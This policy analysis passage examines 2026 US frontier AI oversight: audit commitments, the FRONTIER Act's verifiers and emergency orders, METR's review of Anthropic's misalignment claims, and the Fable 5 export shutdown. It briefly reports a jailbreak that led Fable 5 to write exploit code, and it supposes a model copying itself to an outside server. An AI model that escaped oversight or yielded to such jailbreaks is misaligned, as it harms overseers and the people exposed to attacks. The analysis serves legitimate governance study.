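Mascellino describes four layers in the accord of 29 September. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

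The accord included no dates, but its signatories agreed on several when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Subject | What each company agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Auditor | Engage an outside firm | 31 December 2026 |
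| Roadmap | Make public a plan, with dates, for adding technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards | Adopt internal rules that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Board review | Try to have a committee of independent directors check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

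An auditor hired on 31 December may have no minimum standards to audit against for another month, and the board committee aims to meet by the day those standards are due. Unless a company moves early, its committee will be reviewing plans rather than audit results. The review could still be useful, since a board that finds the auditor's contract too narrow in January has time to change it.

The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord calls for someone to assess whether the controls are working. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that checks controls might visit twice a year, while one that monitors models would need continuous access to them.

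Stan points out that the reported commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, get its first report in 2028 and still meet every date in the table. The commitments also do not specify what qualifies an auditor, who chooses the tests, whether anyone outside the company sees the results, or whom the auditor should warn about a dangerous model.

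A company can set the terms of an audit in its contract with the auditor. A serious contract might require a first report by 30 April 2027, fix the fee in advance, and give the auditor access to unreleased models and unredacted logs. It might also let the auditor publish its conclusions and alert CAISI within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. If companies published these terms, outsiders could see which of them had commissioned a real audit.

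The promises are voluntary, but a developer that lies about keeping them could violate SB 53's ban on misleading safety claims. For example, a developer might have to defend itself in court if it advertised a thorough outside audit when the auditor had read only documents the developer selected.

### Compliance audits and licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as H.R. 9925, a large frontier developer would hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its framework. A very large frontier developer would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer's controls are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk.

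| | White House accord | Compliance audit in the bill | IVO in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Proposed | Proposed |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | The developer | The developer, from licensed organizations |
| Independence | External; no reported detail | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding |
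| Access | No reported detail | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted; the developer may restrict notes and copies | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted; security rules must be narrowly tailored |
| Frequency | No reported schedule | Yearly | At least every six months, and whenever an earlier finding stops being valid |
| Publication | No reported duty | Summary and redacted report within 30 days of receipt | Same |
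| Duty to warn officials | None reported | None | Within 72 hours of determining that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

The compliance auditor's report would describe any material departure from the framework and the reason for it. It would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out. Checking their authority could be useful because a rule that nobody has the power to enforce often seems adequate when written down.

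Like the accord, however, the bill sets no deadline for the compliance auditor's report. It sets only a date for retaining the auditor and a 30-day limit for publishing the report after it arrives. The US attorney general would get only a redacted copy, even on request, but could demand the full version of an IVO report. There seems to be no good reason for the difference, since a lawyer deciding whether to sue needs to see exactly how the developer broke its framework.

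To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will prescribe fixes and check them, how it will keep its methods current, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every element adequate, and would have to revoke the license if the plan was materially misleading, or if the IVO seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence, fell behind the technology or broke its other duties under the bill.

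An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. This gives the IVO a strong reason to look for problems. It may also encourage long, defensive lists of recommendations, since the IVO could lose its license over any problem it left out. Developers may then have trouble telling which few recommendations matter.

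### From finding to warning

Suppose an IVO delivers a report on 1 March 2030 identifying only non-urgent weaknesses. On 1 May, the IVO concludes that a new tool has made the model more dangerous and that its March findings no longer hold.

| | March report | New finding on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| The Under Secretary and the developer receive the IVO's report | 1 March | By 8 May |
| The developer describes its fixes to the IVO | By 15 March | By 15 May, if the report arrives on 8 May |
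| The IVO gives its opinion of the fixes | By 22 March | By 22 May |
| The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | By 31 March | By 29 May |
| The Secretary of Commerce learns of an imminent danger | Does not apply | By 4 May, if the IVO determines on 1 May that the danger is imminent |

The 72-hour period starts when the IVO makes its determination, so a cautious IVO could investigate for weeks first. The bill's deadline for incident reports starts earlier, when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. The same trigger would make sense here. An IVO that reasonably believes a catastrophe is close should notify the government before finishing its analysis.

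The compliance auditor has no duty to warn anyone outside the company, even if it finds something alarming, such as evidence in a log that a model had copied itself to an outside server. The bill also lets the developer impose confidentiality rules on the auditor without an exception for emergencies. Congress should add an exception, which would not burden honest developers.

A more serious weakness is that section 5 doesn't require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO must state whether that is enough. The developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to file or misrepresenting its response. But if the IVO finds the response inadequate, the developer can publish the redacted report and carry on, unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order.

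A reasonable defense of this arrangement is that a private organization shouldn't have a veto over another company's products. But then the government needs a way to order a fix before the danger becomes imminent. The Under Secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, but Section 5 ties its fines to a list of its own subsections, and that list doesn't clearly cover a breach of those rules.

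The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary's licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first IVO with room for a client then got its license on 1 April 2028, very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until October 2029. The duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed no one, so an administration that disliked the system could stop it by finding every applicant's plan inadequate.

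*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill would override state rules on third-party audits and displace the Illinois law. If the preemption took effect early enough, a developer could avoid its first Illinois audit before any federal report existed.

### Who should choose and pay

One objection to all of these arrangements is that the developer chooses its own reviewer. The ban on pay that depends on the result helps, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire a more lenient reviewer the next year. This pressure would be especially strong for an IVO because so few companies would be very large frontier developers. An IVO with two clients that each paid $10 million a year could lose half its income by displeasing one of them.

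Supporters of IVOs hope that competition will produce better methods than a government rulebook. In a statement in Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill's approach, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. But firms compete to please whoever hires them, so if developers hire the IVOs, a fast and undemanding IVO has an advantage, at least until something goes wrong and it loses its license.

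Rep. Trahan has proposed a different approach, which includes guaranteeing access for evaluators and having the government assign them to developers. Assignment would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Evaluators could still compete, but they would do so to satisfy the government. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of an updated summary of her bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

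But an official who assigns evaluators could send the toughest one to a company the president dislikes and the weakest to one the president favors. The bill already lets the Under Secretary grant and revoke licenses, so adding assignment would concentrate a lot of power in one political appointee. Choosing at random among licensed organizations with the right expertise would remove most of this danger. The developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest, but not just because it preferred another one.

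Random assignment works best if the developer doesn't pay the evaluator directly. The bill already charges large developers fees to pay for a registration system, and Congress could fund evaluators the same way. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't threaten to withhold a fee when they dispute a finding.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. It also calls for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. Finally, it proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. This body could review a sample of finished audits and catch a firm that was routinely too lenient with its clients.

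Staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and other organizations that already do this kind of work or could sell it helped write the paper. That makes their practical advice valuable, but it also gives them an interest in concluding that the world needs far more auditing.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims

A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its summer 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, was an adequacy assessment because METR was judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported this claim.

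METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, with safeguards and alignment training contributing less. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities stops holding as capabilities grow, and METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If METR had found strong evidence that the alignment training worked, readers would have more reason to expect the next model to be safe too.

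The review also shows why access to unpublished material matters. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had no legal right to the evidence and no power to make Anthropic strengthen its monitoring, and the public cannot check METR's interpretation of the withheld examples. Still, Anthropic gave a critic material that made the company look worse, and METR was able to publish its judgment, which is more than any law in force would have required.

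### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors learn a great deal from employees, so it matters what happens to employees who talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

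The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

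Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to work with an outside evaluator can still send it a file that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly against people whose criticism it dislikes. Outsiders can't tell what happened here without the policy, the messages and a record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

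Whatever happened, the dispute could make employees elsewhere more guarded with evaluators. Suppose an auditor asks an engineer whether a monitoring system was running during a test. The engineer knows it wasn't, but isn't sure whether the test itself is confidential. An engineer who could be fired for guessing wrong will probably refer the question to the legal department.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections don't cover what an employee tells a private evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give auditors and IVOs access to personnel, but its audit provisions don't protect what those personnel tell them. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a June draft,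 would have protected both employees and independent contractors who provided information about violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper.

Congress could add a rule that answering an auditor's question honestly, within the agreed scope of the audit, is never a breach of company policy. The company could still require people to use a secure channel and keep a record of what they shared. That would protect its secrets and give both sides evidence if they later disagreed about who said what.

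### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's findings. At lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them and examines the whole organization, including internal use, security and decision-making.

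AAL-1 matched the best practice in use when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. It also calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so nobody can currently promise that an audit would expose a developer determined to mislead the auditor.

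The FRONTIER Act's IVO provisions look closest to AAL-2, since an IVO would see unredacted records and examine governance and internal use. Audits under the accord could be at almost any level feasible today, depending on what each company puts in its contract. Two signatories could both announce in January that they had hired an external auditor, even if one auditor would read internal logs and the other would read a slide presentation.

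Even with good access, an auditor checks only a sample. Suppose a developer made several thousand safety decisions in a year and broke its framework in 5 percent of them. An auditor who examined 30 decisions at random would have about a 21 percent chance of finding no violations, because 0.95^30 is about 0.21. Examining 60 would reduce that chance to about 5 percent. Both figures assume that the developer provided a complete list of decisions, which an auditor at a higher level would test.

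This is why critics worry about false reassurance. A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes customers, investors or officials less careful. The objection is strongest against compliance audits, which a developer can easily pass if its own framework requires little. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

As a remedy, they propose that every report state its scope, its level of assurance and the conditions under which its findings hold. Findings would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held. METR's judgment about Anthropic's July models, for example, would lapse once the company had models capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A mature system would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

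The six-monthly IVO reports and the seven-day rule for outdated findings follow much the same logic, but the yearly compliance audit does not. Its report should at least state prominently that following a framework does not make a model safe. Some readers would ignore the warning, but a company would find it harder to advertise the audit as proof of safety.

### Finding enough qualified auditors

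Most people who know how to audit a frontier developer work for one or recently did. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. This would rightly exclude general accounting firms without that experience, but it would also shrink the pool of eligible auditors.

Outside audits may need fewer people than expected. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks, or 28 person-weeks. Ten investigations of that size a year for each of the accord's six signatories would take 1,680 person-weeks, or about 37 people working 46 weeks each. Testing for biological weapons and hacking would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the developers' own workforces.

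Finding 37 people with the right skills and no conflict of interest is harder. Someone who left a developer last month knows where its problems are likely to be, but may still own its shares or hope to return. A two-year cooling-off period would make the auditor more independent, but its knowledge would be badly out of date. A sensible compromise would let recent employees advise on other companies' audits once they had sold their shares, but bar them from auditing their former employer.

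Subcontracting also helps, because an IVO that understands model training could hire biologists for one part of an assessment and security specialists for another, as long as it remained responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

To attract applicants, the bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small nonprofit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and without some limit on liability it might be unable to buy insurance or unwilling to examine the riskiest models.

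But the limit is much too generous. An IVO that carelessly ignored obvious warnings would be immune, and so would one that lied if the only result was property damage. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine, so the main punishment is losing its license. Brundage and colleagues also favor legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a gap in liability. A cap on damages for honest mistakes, with no immunity for recklessness or lies, would protect a careful IVO and still let victims recover damages from a bad one.

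## Restricting or withdrawing a model

If a test or an incident shows that a model is dangerous, its developer can withdraw it, limit who uses it or add safeguards, and the developer's own safety framework may require such steps. Officials have fewer options, because the three state laws set no level of danger at which anyone can order a model off the market, and Congress has never passed a statute specifically to allow such orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result as such an order by using export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries.

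### The Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 request

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners that defend software. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

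Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, even though Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

The letter gave no specific reason. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

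Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested on the same tasks, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and was poor grounds for a worldwide shutdown. Officials might still have worried that someone who got past the safeguards once could soon get further, but they have published no evidence that anyone did.

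On 26 June Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, and staff and computing power for testing them.

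On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It said the government had requested the limited release. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
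| What the government did | Ordered it to get a license for all foreign access | Asked it to begin with a limited release |
| Reason given | None in the letter beyond the legal provisions; officials later cited the risk of spreading the model | Security concerns, with few public details |
| Length | 18 days, from order to withdrawal | 12 days, from limited release to reported approval |
| Review open to the company | A license application or a lawsuit | None, because there was no order to challenge |

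A license application would have been unpromising. Under the main rule Lutnick cited, officials start from a presumption that they will refuse.

### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Conner thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best models overnight.

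The administration says the system is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory license, and officials present the letter to Anthropic as a separate response to a particular risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon. But according to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the order's pathway, and that companies now know this.

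That second remark makes it hard to describe the system as simply voluntary. Conner's label fits the June letter literally, since Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused, though few companies would want to risk the consequences. The arrangement is worse than ordinary licensing in one respect, because it lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and appeal process that licensing usually includes.

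### Does export law reach a chatbot?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology by telling a company it needs a license. The statute's text on FindLaw applies this power to technology the government has already identified through a process with a notice and comment period, so a court would want to know whether Anthropic's models had gone through that process.

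The other provision is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets officials require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS has often done this through "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* finds the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. A lawyer in Toronto drafting contracts with Fable 5 seems to pose little risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence. The government could reply that a spy can also open an account in Toronto, and that a company unable to check nationality would not catch the spy.

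A more basic question is whether letting someone abroad use a model counts as an export. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

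The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can distill Fable 5 by training its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. With much effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and thinks some dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would support an order to block those answers much better than it would support a ban on every foreign user.

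No court has decided any of this. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June because its Canadian staff had lost access, then dropped the case when they regained it, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case would have been difficult to win anyway, because US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but *Out of Control*, a law journal article about a different export rule, calls domestic challenges "relative long shots".

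Export law is also limited as a safety tool because it doesn't cover Americans. The June order took Fable 5 away from them only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that could reliably identify American users could obey the same order and keep selling a dangerous model to them, or keep using it internally with American staff.

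### Other existing powers

The president's emergency economic powers cover many dealings with foreigners, but Congress excluded "informational materials", and a model's answers may fall under that exclusion. An order on foreign threats to American information technology mainly targets imports. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers both weaker than the export rules. Mayer Brown suggests a clearer use of export law, in which BIS would publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know which models the control covered, but the doubts about remote access would remain.

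The government can also stop buying from a company. That can cost the company a lot of money, but its models stay on the market.

An executive order cannot fill the gap, because it must rest on a power Congress has granted. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. A presidential order requiring a developer to delete a model would face the same objection unless a statute supported it.

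### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on LegiScan, would give the Secretary of Commerce a specific power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only where safeguards are missing. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model.

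| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons, made while a provisional order is in effect |
| The developer's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close | A hearing first, if the developer asked for one within 10 days of the provisional order |
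| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable for up to 90 more each time on a new finding |
| Report to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Court review | Only constitutional claims, until there is a final order | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court there |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The decision would be due within 30 days of the developer's request. To overturn a final order in court, the developer would have to show that it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the judge paused it. Congress would get a report on the use of these powers at least every six months.

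Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation for each day it continued, or $450 million for one violation lasting the full 45 days. Anyone who broke an order willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This is a serious drafting problem because a risk can be present long before any harm is close. A model with a small but material chance of helping to cause a disaster in 2030 presents that risk today, so the Secretary could argue that the risk is imminent. Congress should limit the definition to cases where the harm itself is close, or where waiting for an ordinary process would make it much harder to prevent.

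The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for conducting one, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that could serve as a starting point for those methods. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things.

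### The June case under the bill

Suppose section 8 had been law in June, Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June, and Anthropic had requested a hearing on 15 June.

| Date | Under section 8 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic gets an order stating its preliminary basis, the criteria for lifting it and any fix that would help | Anthropic got a letter without specific reasons |
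| 15 June | Committees in Congress have the order by now | The government had still not published its legal basis |
| 26 June | If Anthropic also applied on 12 June to have the order lifted, Lutnick must answer by now | Approved organizations regained Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick must lift the order if the new classifier meets the stated criteria | Lutnick withdrew the controls |
| 15 July | Last day for the hearing decision | Both models had been back for two weeks |
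| 22 July | The provisional order lapses if the decision came on 15 July and no final order replaced it | |

A final order issued on 15 July could have lasted until 13 October without renewal.

Under the bill, Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix and could have seen the evidence at the hearing, though the models would not necessarily have come back sooner. Lutnick could also have left Fable 5 running for everyone while blocking the kind of request that Amazon had used.

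Lutnick would have struggled to justify a final order based on the public facts. The order requires a finding of catastrophic risk, and a model's help with a cyber weapon counts toward that risk only if the help is "not publicly available". Anthropic says that publicly available models gave the same help. The government might have had better evidence, but would have had to produce it.

Yet Anthropic might never have got a judge to consider this. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lifts the provisional order or lets it lapse, there is no final order to trigger review. Another clause lets developers sue over restrictions that don't follow section 8, but the specific ban on reviewing provisional orders would probably take precedence. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under the bill they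 could have begun and ended without any court ruling on the evidence.

### How exclusive is the exclusive route?

The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable, even if the president imposed it.

The last few words of that description matter because Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, not catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could send the same letter and say it was unrelated to section 8. The developer could reply that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but it would need evidence of what officials were thinking. The bill would do even less about a request like the one to OpenAI, because making a voluntary request "unenforceable" would have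 no effect.

Congress could close most of this gap by making section 8 the only way to restrict access to a running model based on its capabilities. Export law could still control the transfer of weights abroad, the use it suits best.

### Corrective orders and the SAFE AI Act

Emergency orders are poorly suited to ordinary safety failures. Suppose an independent verification organization finds that a developer's monitors miss a third of its agents' actions, and nobody expects an imminent disaster. Shutting down the model would be excessive, but under section 5 of the bill, the developer could publish the finding and continue operating as before.

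A corrective order would suit this case better. It could give the developer 30 days to start monitoring the remaining actions while the model stayed in use, and restrict the model only if the developer missed the deadline. Rep. Trahan has proposed corrective orders, which would add the missing step between a recommendation and a shutdown. Because they would apply to less urgent dangers, there would be time for a hearing before an order took effect.

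The SAFE AI Act's outline also includes an emergency power. How it compares with section 8 will depend on what the bill text requires officials to prove, how long an order lasts and how soon a judge can review it.

### Speed, due process and political misuse

There is a strong case for letting officials act before a hearing. If someone posts a jailbreak that lets anyone write working attacks on hospital software, criminals could use it within a day. The developer would usually fix the problem itself, but it might dispute the evidence or hesitate to give up the revenue. If officials then had to wait 30 days for a hearing decision, criminals could keep using the jailbreak in the meantime.

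Mistaken orders also do harm, including to security, because defenders lose the model along with attackers. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has flaws that need patching and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for each one. Anthropic warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic may be exaggerating, but no developer can currently guarantee that nobody can jailbreak its model.

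Political misuse is also a real risk, as Anthropic's history shows. In February and March, after a dispute over military use of its models, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the government's record for those actions, "The record is slim." When the export order came in June, Hegseth publicly celebrated it.

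This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite. The Amazon report was real, officials restricted OpenAI's release soon afterward, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether security or a grudge motivated the decision. Conner warns, for example, that an administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

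Section 8 would make misuse harder by requiring reasons and sending them to Congress, but it would still leave considerable room for misuse. The Secretary, a political appointee, would choose the hearing officer and could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but each new model involves new facts. A Secretary who disliked a company that released four models a year could suspend each one for 45 days, or 180 days in all, without ever issuing a final order that a court could review.

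If the government has no specific power to restrict a model, officials facing a real emergency will use whatever law is available, as they did in June, and that law may not cover the people they need to stop. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favoritism. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that Congress create both a credible evaluator and a narrow emergency power, because each would work badly without the other.

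The best compromise is to let the Secretary act immediately but bring in a judge much sooner. A provisional order could last 14 days and be extended only if a judge finds that the evidence supports doing so. The judge could review secret evidence in private with help from a technical expert whom neither side employs. If the Secretary can send Congress the basis for an order within three days, it is reasonable to require that it be ready for a court within two weeks.

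## Dividing the work among federal agencies

No single federal agency is in charge of frontier AI. The NSA judges how well models can hack, and CAISI tests them for a wider range of dangers. Treasury organizes fixes for software flaws, CISA defends civilian networks, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, can restrict foreign access to a model. Since October 2026, a White House task force has tried to coordinate this work. Congress wrote almost none of this division of labor into law, so a president can change it alone, and Trump has done so repeatedly in 2026.

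### Who does what now

Executive Order 14409 makes Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the classified hacking benchmark and for the voluntary framework on early access. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the benchmark and Treasury first for the framework, but the order does not name a lead agency for either.

The three must also consult White House offices and the Commerce Department. A May draft had them consult the director of NIST directly, but the signed version adds the Commerce Secretary, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director now speaks on the Secretary's behalf, which could make it harder for the director to press a technical objection that the Secretary doesn't share.

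Under the same White House order, Treasury runs a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches to send out first. CISA helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Justice Department prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers.

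| Function | Who does it now | Gap | Double role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The NSA director sets the hacking threshold; NIST and CAISI write voluntary guidance | No binding federal standard for any danger | The NSA director also applies the threshold |
| Testing | Agencies run the classified hacking benchmark; CAISI tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks | Developers can refuse, and loss of control is nobody's stated focus | The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and BIS, which can restrict a model |
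| Receiving reports | A defense undersecretary is building a channel for developers' warnings; Treasury's clearinghouse handles software flaws | No federal AI law requires a developer to report an incident | The Defense Department also uses AI models |
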